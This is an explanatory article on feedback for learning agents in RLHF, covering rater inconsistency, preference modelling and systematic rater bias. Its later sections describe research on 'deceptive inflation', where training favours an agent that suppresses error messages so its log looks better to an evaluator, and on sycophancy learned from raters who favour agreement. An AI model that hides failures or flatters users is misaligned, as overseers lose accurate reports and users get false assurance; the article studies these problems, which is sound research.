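# Oracle feedback: its consistency and its alignment with an agent's objectives

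## What feedback is supposed to tell a learning agent

Oracle feedback is information from an outside source about what a learning agent should do or how well it has done. The source may be a person, a group of people, another model or a program. Researchers often call it an oracle, a term for anything a program can query, whether or not its answers are right. An oracle can contradict itself, or it can consistently give answers that lead the agent away from what its designers wanted. These faults need different remedies, and a learner often cannot tell from the answers alone which one it faces.

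### Agents, policies and rewards

An agent is a program that observes its situation, acts, and observes what follows. Its policy is a rule that gives, for each situation, an action or a set of probabilities over actions. In reinforcement learning, the agent also receives a number called the reward after acting, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

The usual mathematical description of this loop is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, a reward for each action in each state, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent looks for the policy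 with the highest expected total discounted reward.

A robot arm fits this description, with joint positions as states and motor commands as actions. A language model does too. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) treats the prompt plus the text written so far as the state, and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action. The reward usually arrives once, when the answer is complete, so many methods treat the whole answer as one action.

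In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but for most tasks nobody knows how to write down a reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The designer would have to compute success from the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly captures the task will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. It therefore helps to distinguish three terms. The intended objective is what the designers or users want, whether or not anyone has written it down. The true reward is a number that measures the intended objective. The observed reward is what the feedback source reports, and it is the only one of the three that training can use.

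### Kinds of feedback

A person could type in a reward after every action, but the agent would then spend most of its time waiting, and people find it hard to keep such numbers consistent. Researchers therefore ask for feedback that is easier to give.

The simplest feedback marks an action as right or wrong. Action advice tells the agent what to do. A rating puts a number on an output, while a preference comparison records only which of two outputs is better. Feedback can also come without a judge, from a checker. This is a program that marks each output right or wrong, such as a test suite for code or a matcher that compares a final answer with a stored one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) lists training on such results, under the name "verifiable rewards", among the recent extensions of learning from people. A language model can also give ratings or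 comparisons in place of a human, and is then called a model judge.

Comparisons became the standard form of feedback for language models. Christiano and colleagues chose them because people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Chaudhari and colleagues add that each output gives the judge a baseline for the other, and that ranking N outputs yields N(N−1)/2 comparisons, while rating them yields N numbers. But each comparison carries little information, because it doesn't record how much better the winner was or why.

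### From comparisons to a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns such judgements into behaviour. The version that most later work follows comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, who used it at OpenAI to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

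1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained the model to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. The model produced between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and contractors ranked them. The team then trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two answers the contractors would prefer.
3. The language model answered 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to raise the scores. A penalty kept the policy from drifting far from the model that imitation had produced.

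Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which is over a hundred times larger.

The reward model is there because people are slow and training is hungry. In the earlier work by Christiano and colleagues, humans judged less than 1% of what the agent did, and a learned reward covered the rest. To get from comparisons to numbers, both teams used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired contests. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two outputs, the probability that the source prefers A is

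P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1. With this gap of 1, the source should prefer A about 73% of the time. With no gap the probability is 50%, and with a gap of 3 it is about 95%. Chess ratings work the same way, in that the difference in points gives each player's chance of winning. Training applies the formula in reverse. If 73 of 100 judgements favour A, the best-fitting gap is ln(73/27), or about 1. With many outputs, the goal of training is to find the rewards that make the recorded comparisons most probable.

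Comparisons provide information only about the gaps between rewards. Adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction, so comparisons can never fix the absolute level, as Liu and colleagues point out. The size of a gap is estimated from how often judgements disagree. If all 100 judgements favour output A over output B, the best-fitting gap is infinite, and the data show the order of the two outputs but not the distance between them. The method therefore needs some inconsistency to set the scale, and this inconsistency has to be more frequent when two outputs are close and rare when they are far apart. People also make mistakes on easy comparisons. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability of either answer at 95% however large the gap.

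### What the pipeline takes for granted

The fitted reward then stands in for the true one. Kaufmann and colleagues note that researchers tacitly assume both rewards lead to the same best policy. This holds only if a stable preference exists, the question captures it, and pooling many answers recovers it.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes the belief in a stable preference as a "stable target" assumption, under which one response to a given prompt has a fixed probability of beating another, and disagreement is noise around that probability. Chaudhari and colleagues express the idea as an "oracular reward", a fixed function from prompt and output to a number, which governs any feedback a person gives. Under this assumption, a rater who scores an answer on Monday and again on Friday is measuring the same quantity twice, but people often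 do not behave that way.

InstructGPT shows how much it matters what feedback is meant to convey. Its contract labelers judged answers to prompts that other people had written, so they had to guess what those users wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that the guess could be wrong. The labelers' instructions also changed between training and evaluation. When a user asked for something potentially harmful, labelers put helpfulness first while producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". A labeler who followed both sets of instructions carefully could therefore rank the same two answers in opposite orders.

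Pooling feedback from many annotators can also hide real disagreement. The training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The standard Bradley-Terry model assumes that all annotators share one preference, so it treats their disagreements as noise. If 60 raters firmly want short answers and 40 firmly want long ones, the model produces a reward gap of about 0.4 in favour of short answers, a mild preference that none of the raters holds. Chaudhari and colleagues note that a reward averaged over annotators may match no single person. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had used the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their labelers and researchers.

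### Consistency and alignment

A source is consistent when it gives the same or compatible answers to the same or equivalent questions. (In interactive reinforcement learning, researchers also use "consistency" for the probability C that an answer is right, which is a different property.) Feedback is aligned to the degree that following it achieves the intended objective. A source can be consistent without giving aligned feedback, and vice versa.

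| | Aligned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistent** | A program that always prefers the clip with more task reward | Viewers who approve a robot hand that only seems to grasp an object |
| **Inconsistent** | Simulated raters who err at random but favour the better output on average | Human labels on a robot-hand task that contradict its reward more often than not |

The program in the table is a "synthetic oracle" that Christiano and colleagues built for testing. It looked up each clip's reward and always chose the clip with the higher one. On simulated robots, agents trained on 1,400 of its answers did slightly better than agents trained directly on the reward.

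In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a robot that was supposed to pick things up learned instead to place its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the human evaluators. More evaluators watching through the same camera would have seen the same illusion. The team solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth.

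*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested random error by using the Bradley-Terry formula to generate 300,000 labels, 33.6% of which differed from their noise-free versions. The scaling trend seen with clean labels still held, with a slightly looser fit. The paper's theory predicts the same trend under noise, but only with more comparisons.

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that 60% and 55% of the human labels in two datasets of a simulated hand manipulating a pen contradicted the task's programmed reward. Rates this close to half suggest that the raters were mostly guessing, but raters who consistently applied a wrong rule to some of the clips could produce the same rates. The programmed reward may also not fully capture what the task requires. One of the robots that Christiano and colleagues trained did better with human feedback than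 with the synthetic oracle's, apparently because the humans had been asked to favour an upright posture, which the programmed reward encouraged less effectively.

### Noise and systematic error

Two kinds of error underlie the table. Noise varies from answer to answer, so it averages out over many answers, but systematic error has the same direction each time and remains after averaging.

A synthetic experiment in *ABC-Align* (2026) simulates both inconsistent and misaligned feedback. Each item has 20 features, and its true reward is a weighted sum of them. A simulated annotator compares two items by true reward but adds a random number to the difference before answering. A "biased teacher" adds no random number but uses slightly wrong weights. Asking the annotator about the same pair enough times, with fresh randomness each time, will produce a majority for the better item. Repetition doesn't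 correct the teacher, which gives the same wrong answer every time on any pair whose order its weights reverse.

Voting shows the difference in numbers. Let five independent sources answer a question with two possible answers, each right 70% of the time. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837

Taking a majority vote among independent sources of feedback improves accuracy if each source is right more than half the time, and reduces it if each is right less than half the time. If each source is right 70% of the time, a majority of five is right 83.7% of the time and a majority of 25 about 98%. If each is right only 40% of the time, those figures fall to 31.7% and about 15%.

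This is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its conditions: a correct answer exists, each voter is more likely right than wrong, and the voters' errors are independent. Independence is the hardest to secure. Even people who never speak to each other share evidence, concepts and working conditions, which make their errors coincide. In the extreme case, five sources all misread the same 30% of questions and get the rest right. The majority is then right 70% of the time, no better than one source, and its mistakes are unanimous. High agreement between sources is evidence of consistency, but it is weak evidence of alignment unless there is some reason to think their errors are independent.

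Bias in raters' judgements also passes into the reward model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give a hypothetical case in which raters make 20% of their judgements under strain, and strain raises their preference for one style of answer by 15 percentage points. The preference rate for an evenly matched pair moves from 50% to 53%, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.12 where there should be none. Collecting more labels makes the estimate of this gap more precise but does not remove it. Shared conditions also reduce how much information a large workforce provides. In their illustrative figures, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Nobody has yet measured either effect in real preference data.

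A bias in feedback is harmless to an agent trained on comparisons if it affects all outputs equally. A rater who scores everything one point too high, for example, raises both outputs by the same amount, so the error cancels. The results in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) are consistent with this. Systematic calibration shifts in the labels barely affected the reward models, while random labels did more damage as their share grew. Accuracy on a standard benchmark was 80% when a quarter of the labels were random and 53%, close to chance, when all of them were. By contrast, in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025), where the system had to predict the ratings themselves, shifts of up to two points hurt more than random scatter. A bias is dangerous to an agent trained on comparisons if it favours some outputs over others, as when every rater prefers the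 longer answer.

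## Why one person gives conflicting answers

In the Bradley-Terry model, a person's answers vary randomly around a fixed preference. Survey researchers and psychologists have found other reasons why people contradict themselves, and in some of these cases the person has no fixed preference.

### Answers without an opinion

Interviewers for an American election survey put the same political questions to the same people in 1956, 1958 and 1960. *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) compared the answers and found that on some issues they changed almost as if people were replying at random. Converse concluded that many people had no real opinion on these issues and answered anyway. He later called such answers "non-attitudes".

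Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this research to RLHF. They note that people answer questions they have no opinion on because they want to cooperate or don't want to look ignorant, and that the pattern of answers shifts sharply when a survey adds an "I don't know" option. Raters who must pick a winner or a number don't have that option. The team concedes that the parallel has limits. Comparing two concrete answers is often easier than stating a position on an abstract policy, and when one answer is clearly better, most raters probably do have a stable preference. The problem is more likely when raters judge harmfulness, political neutrality or emotional support.

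### Preferences built on the spot

A person can have relevant opinions and still have no ready answer. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes evidence that people often build a preference when someone asks for it. Some of that evidence comes from gambles that Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied in 1971. When offered one gamble that will probably pay a small sum and another that will occasionally pay a large one, many people choose the first but put a higher price on the second. A common explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize.

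A person with a settled preference should put the gambles in the same order whether choosing between them or pricing them, which is why Lichtenstein and Slovic treat the two methods as equivalent in *The Construction of Preference*. Slovic asks in what sense the preference exists if equivalent methods give opposite orders. Similarly, a team that collects comparisons and a team that collects ratings might get opposite orders for the same two outputs from the same person, even if that person is consistent within each method.

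The wording and position of options can also change which one a person chooses. Ghafouri and colleagues give the standard example of a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate", which state the same fact but lead people to different choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts an experiment in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and they instead described differences in quality that did not exist.

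One explanation for these effects is that people hold many considerations about a topic and use whichever come to mind. A rater might notice on Monday that a chatbot's answer is balanced, and on Friday that it is evasive. This variation still carries information. If someone prefers output A in 75% of contexts, Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a reward model can reasonably learn a weak preference for A. They object to treating a rater's choices the same way when there is no preference behind them or when they follow the wording or the layout.

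Wu tested how firmly raters hold the preferences they report. Fifty people chose the better of two chatbot answers and then explained their choice on a second page. On a fifth of the trials, that page presented the rejected answer as their choice. They failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs. One rater chose an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus, then praised the rejected answer for its accuracy, although that answer called Lucifer a planet.

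A fluent written reason is therefore weak evidence of a settled preference. The raters might still have made the same choices if asked again. They may have forgotten the exact text or trusted the website, and some of their explanations drew on the answer they had originally chosen.

### Inattention and fatigue

Some contradictions arise because the rater didn't read properly. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) dropped 151 of 972 judgements because raters had failed attention checks, left pairs incomplete or behaved oddly in other ways. People under time pressure also tend to use quick rules, such as favouring whatever looks thorough.

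Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that inattention explains most of the conflicts they found, because the conflicts vary with wording and type of content and persist among people who pass attention checks. But a rater can pass a check and still skim the next item, and skimming would affect answers to borderline items most. The team names fatigue as a possible cause but did not measure it, so its share of the inconsistency is unknown.

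### Four kinds of response

To separate these causes, Ghafouri and colleagues divide responses into four types. They illustrate the types with PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. They found 44 pairs of ratings in which one person scored identical answers from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart, and they assigned each pair to a type.

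| Type | What lies behind the answer | Example, with one person's scores | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A judgement built from whatever stood out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or careless reading | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | 4 |
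| Genuine preference | A real attitude, here an unsettled one | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 | 1 |

The team would handle each type differently. It would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, improve the questions that produce constructed preferences, fix the task or screen the raters when there are artifacts, and train on genuine preferences.

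The counts are weak evidence about ratings in general, because the team selected these pairs for being inconsistent. The team also classified the pairs, partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content. It classified all 18 conflicts over greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but that result was almost certain under a rule that treats greetings as content nobody has preferences about. Raters may instead have been confused about the scale, giving a greeting 100 because nothing is wrong with the reply and 50 because nothing is special about it. Those conflicts would then be measurement artifacts.

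### Four tests of consistency

A single answer cannot show which type it belongs to. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore propose asking again under changed conditions that should make no difference to someone with a settled preference. They describe four tests:

- **Time.** The rater sees the same item on another occasion. Low consistency suggests non-attitudes.
- **Framing.** The rater sees the same request in different words. Large changes suggest constructed preferences.
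- **Order.** The rater compares the same two outputs in swapped positions. Changes suggest that the rater is settling for the first acceptable option or is anchored by it.
- **Related items.** The rater judges different items that involve the same value, such as privacy. Scores that don't correlate suggest that the rater has no coherent position on it, or has one that is still unsettled.

For the first three tests, a rater's score is the share of repeated items on which both answers match:

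consistency = matching pairs / repeated pairs

On a two-way choice, random answers would produce a score near 0.5. On a 100-point scale, it is unrealistic to expect exact matches, so the team counts two ratings as matching if they are within about 15 points of each other.

For the simplest version, the team suggests repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per person. In its worked example, 500 repeated ratings add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Fifteen to 20 repeats are enough to catch someone who answers at random but not to rank careful raters, because with 20 repeats, a person whose true rate of repeating an answer is 75% will usually score between 55% and 95%.

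### How often ratings conflict

Ghafouri and colleagues also estimated how common conflicts are, using PRISM and a second dataset. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people each rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Raters saw an example for each end of the scale, and many of the prompts were deliberately borderline, so a person's rating of a prompt could shift considerably.

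Ghafouri and colleagues paired similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points. By this rule, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

Neither figure reliably measures how often people contradict themselves. In PRISM, the chatbot gave identical answers in only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs. In the other 71, the answers differed at least slightly, so the rater may have been right to score them differently. The paper's appendix also reports a much higher inconsistency rate for PRISM, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, and does not explain the difference.

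The PluriHarms figure is based on seven pairs of prompts. The team judged the two prompts equivalent in three pairs and considered one more harmful in the other four. In about 106 of the 240 pairs of ratings counted as "inconsistent", the rater agreed with the team about which prompt was more harmful and scored it more than 15 points higher.

The three pairs of equivalent prompts give a better measure. Across 281 pairs of ratings, 70.8% were within 15 points of each other and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. This measure still relies on a single researcher's judgment of which prompts were equivalent. In a small follow-up survey with two reworded pairs, 2 of the 15 participants changed their rating by 15 points or more on at least one pair.

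Two of these pairs show that similar amounts of individual inconsistency can be either noise or systematic error. On a question about how security researchers take software apart, 22.2% of raters changed their rating by more than 30 points between wordings, but the average hardly changed (48.2 and 49.3) because ratings moved in both directions. On the reactor request, 24.2% changed their rating by that much, and the average fell from 79.6 to 64.7. Averaging over more raters would cancel the first kind of change but not the second. If the two reactor prompts are equivalent, a reward model trained on these ratings would learn that one phrasing of a dangerous request is safer.

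### Removing the least consistent raters

Conflicting answers matter most when they change what a model learns. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the less consistent raters from PluriHarms changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half also gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average.

This filter did not use a retest. It compared how much a person's ratings varied within one theme, such as privacy, with how much they would vary in a random set of the same person's ratings:

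inconsistency ratio = variance within the theme / expected variance of a random set of the same size

A ratio near 1 means the theme explains almost none of the variation in a person's scores. But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in severity. A rater who gives 20 to a mild prompt about self-harm and 95 to a severe one raises their ratio, though both scores may be right. The filter may therefore remove some people because they distinguish mild prompts from severe ones.

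The flips come from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote, with scores above 50 counting as harmful. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing from the more consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts, and drawing from the less consistent half flipped 11. Removing the less consistent raters therefore changed 11.3% of the verdicts, and only the two counts added together come close to 18.6%. Some of these flips would probably occur with any split of the raters, because so many prompts are borderline.

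Teams could not have identified the inconsistent raters in advance from their age, education, politics or psychological traits, which predicted almost none of the variation in the ratio. The ratio depended more on the theme than on the person. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering raters this way produces a better reward model. The filter made the verdicts stricter, which is an improvement only if the stricter verdicts are closer to what the designers want.

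### Retests on other tasks

Few researchers run a true retest, in which the same person judges the same item twice. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves. They then had 16 people label 200 texts twice for offensiveness, sentiment and two more technical properties.

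In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people chose between two answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, and ten of them returned to repeat some choices. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, reported high stability in eight people's ratings of how similar two answers were. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), the author marked up the grammar of medieval Latin documents and later came across many of the same phrases again.

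| Study | Judgement | Delay | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Which answer is better | Three days | 68.0% (51 of 75) |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | Which label fits a text | Two weeks | 74.2% |
| Qiu and colleagues | How similar two answers are, from 1 to 5 | At least 12 items | 67% to 79% (16 to 19 of 24) |
| *Correction as Annotation* | Which grammatical label applies | Weeks or months | Over 99% |

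The "high stability" that Qiu and colleagues reported depends on the measure. Their raters repeated the exact score about as often as people in the other studies repeated a choice or a label, but every changed score moved by only one point. Exact repetition is harder on a five-point scale than on a two-way choice, so these raters probably were steadier. Their task was also easier, because the instructions defined each point on the scale and included worked examples, they gave the repeat scores in the same session, and they didn't have to say which answer was better.

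Delay probably explains part of the difference. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people became less consistent as the delay grew, one over a week to a month and the other over minutes to days. But the Latin annotations stayed the same for months, so the type of decision matters too. Grammar has rules that settle most cases, and the Latin documents are full of stock phrases. The author treats the 99% as an upper limit for the rest of the work.

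*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes a single expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled what each segment did in the story. When the expert repeated the task months later, they divided the texts in much the same places but gave the segments different labels.

The choice of items also affects how often people agree with themselves. Abercrombie and colleagues picked texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so their 74.2% rate probably understates how consistent people are on ordinary texts. Individual rates ranged from 67.5% to 81.5%, so a few careless raters did not cause the result. Two different people agreed on 66.7% of labels on average, only slightly less often than people agreed with themselves.

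In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who had called one answer "much better" chose it again 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for "slightly better". With only 46 and 29 comparisons, the gap could be chance, but it fits the Bradley-Terry model, which predicts more reversals when two outputs are close. A rater who moved from "slightly better" to "about the same" also counted as inconsistent, so some of the changes may have been minor.

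A retest rate on its own cannot show whether raters have weak preferences or none. Suppose there are no ties, and a person picks their favourite of two outputs with probability p each time. The chance of the same answer twice is

p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement rate of 68% then gives p = 0.8, a moderate preference on every pair. But the rate would also be 68% if the person had firm preferences on 36% of pairs and flipped a coin on the rest, since 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. Every comparison is informative in the first case, but nearly two thirds are worthless in the second. Asking a third time doesn't help distinguish the cases, because all three answers would match 52% of the time in both. Asking a fourth time helps only slightly, since all four answers would match 41% of the time in the first case and 44% in the second. A team would learn more by asking how strong each preference is, or by checking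 which kinds of item produce the reversals.

### What a consistency test cannot detect

A consistency test can reveal only inconsistencies caused by what it changes between trials. A rater who always favours the answer on the right will pass a retest that keeps the same layout but fail one that swaps the sides. A rater who remembers their first answer can pass by repeating it, so the delay between the test and the retest matters.

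Repeating a question won't reveal that a rater misunderstands it in the same way every time. Suppose the designers want "helpful" to mean that a user can act on the answer, but one rater takes it to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each may give the same judgements on different days and with the outputs in either order. Their preferences are genuine, but they are about something the designers didn't ask for. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest finding such misreadings by interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria, or by testing statistically whether particular items work differently for different groups of people.

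## How steady human judgements can miss the objective

People can answer consistently and still reward the wrong behaviour. They may misread a criterion, see too little of what the agent did, misjudge what it can do, or favour answers that are agreeable, long or polished. These errors are systematic, so collecting more answers from the same people won't remove them.

### Seeing only part of what the agent did

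The evaluators who approved a robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object wanted the right thing but had a poor view. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns in such cases. Their evaluator sees only observations, such as a log file, and assigns a probability to each course of events that could have produced them. The evaluator then compares logs by their apparent value:

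apparent value of a log = sum of (probability of each course of events × its true total reward)

The evaluator's choices still follow the Bradley-Terry formula, but with apparent values in place of true ones. With enough comparisons, training therefore selects the policy that looks best to the evaluator.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent has installed a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and can now try to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. Success adds 10 points and failure costs 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, and a hidden failure costs 1 point more than an open one. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent either stopped after the driver (worth 1) or hid a failure (worth −5). An evaluator who finds these equally likely gives the log an apparent value of

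0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2

An openly logged failure is worth −4 and looks like −4. Hiding a failure therefore makes it look 2 points better while making it 1 point worse. If the installation succeeds half the time, the options compare as follows:

| What the agent does | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Installs CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

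Training selects the policy that hides errors. Lang and colleagues call this "deceptive inflation", meaning that the learned policy looks better to the evaluator than the best policy does, and the evaluator overestimates it more. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. In this example, training favours hiding errors unless the evaluator is more than 83% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure.

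Suspicion can cause a different problem. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the driver. An evaluator who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure values the silent log at −4.4. Trying the installation openly has a true and apparent value of −2.5, so training selects an attempt that will probably fail. Lang and colleagues call this "overjustification", where a policy gives up true reward but the evaluator underestimates it less. In a milder case, an agent prints a long log that nobody wants because the evaluator would otherwise doubt that a silent installation had worked. The paper compares this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting on last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next step.

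By the main theorem, if the same events always produce the same observations, a policy that looks best but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best. The theorem assumes an evaluator who weighs the possibilities perfectly, which the team considers optimistic. The team's experiments used simulated evaluators on small problems like this one, so they don't show how often either failure occurs with real people.

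A learner could try to correct for the evaluator's limited view. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes treating feedback as a judgement of what the evaluator believes happened. If an evaluator approves because they think a robot has grasped a ball, the learner should conclude that grasping is good, not that hovering in front of the ball is. Lang and colleagues tried a version of this in four simulations where ordinary RLHF had failed. When given the evaluator's exact beliefs, the learner found the best policy in three of them, though they attribute one of those successes to luck.

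In the remaining simulation, a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so comparisons reveal only an average of the two rewards. A learner could assign a very high reward to success while suppressing errors, and a correspondingly low one to success without suppressing them, and still predict every comparison correctly. It would then hide errors despite having a perfect model of the evaluator.

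### Misjudging what the agent can do

Someone who sees everything can still give harmful feedback if they overestimate the agent's ability. Suppose a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but an imperfect driver that learns to prefer it may go over the edge. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) propose in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that people judge an action partly by how they expect the agent to behave afterwards.

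Suppose a safe action is worth 0, and a risky one leads to a win worth 1 or a loss worth −1, depending on the agent's later choices. A rater who expects the agent to win 80% of the time values the risky action at 0.6 and prefers it. If the trained agent wins only 40% of the time, the risky action is worth −0.2.

The ideal rater in this theory doesn't assume perfect behaviour. They hold whatever beliefs lead to the best policy that training can produce from the available comparisons. If a rater's estimate of one action's value in one state differs from this ideal by δ, the resulting policy loses at most

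δ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, an error of 1 point can cost up to 10. The bound applies to noise-free comparisons of single steps and a policy that can obey them all. It describes the worst case, since an error matters less if the agent rarely reaches the state.

The team also simulated an agent on a grid with a goal and a cliff. Some of the agent's moves were random, and the simulated rater either knew how many or assumed there were none. The table gives the average return after training:

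| Share of random moves | Rater assumes none | Rater knows the share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

Raters who assumed that agents had perfect control favoured routes beside the cliff, and the agents that made more errors often fell off. But accurate beliefs about the agents' control gave only a small advantage at a 30% error rate, and at 10% they gave a worse result than assuming perfect control. The simulation therefore supports the theory only for agents that err often.

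To test whether such beliefs affect real people, Dandekar and colleagues showed participants pairs of clips of legal driving, one faster and one more cautious. Beforehand, one group watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. The team analysed 46 people per group and used only answers given with extreme confidence.

People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we draw one person from each group, the chance that the one who saw the crash is more cautious exceeds the reverse chance by 31 percentage points. Neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video. A single video can therefore shift preferences somewhat, but the study doesn't show how accurate people's initial beliefs were.

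### Favouring agreement, length and polish

Raters may also favour qualities the designers weren't looking for. Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, is the best-studied example. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in 15,000 comparisons between pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset that the AI company Anthropic collected from crowdworkers. A language model labelled how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and the team fitted a statistical model to predict the human choice from these labels.

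Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer people preferred. Truthfulness also helped, but no single feature changed an answer's probability of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. In a second experiment, crowdworkers without internet access compared answers that corrected a misconception with persuasive answers that endorsed it. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. These workers didn't hold the misconceptions, so some of their errors probably came from not knowing the facts.

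Agreement is often appropriate, however, because users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore separated valid claims from invalid ones. They studied HH-RLHF and two other datasets: Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers from competing models, and Community Alignment, where annotators in five countries compare answers. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more, minus the share in which it agreed less, in percentage points:

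| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claim | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and in all three datasets the two answers being compared usually agreed with the user equally. But on invalid moral claims, the preference is strong in Chatbot Arena and slightly reversed in Community Alignment. Part of the difference may be that Chatbot Arena voters are often judging whether an answer should endorse their own view. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes user studies that fit this explanation, in which people rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use them again. The datasets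 also contain different prompts and answers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of who is judging.

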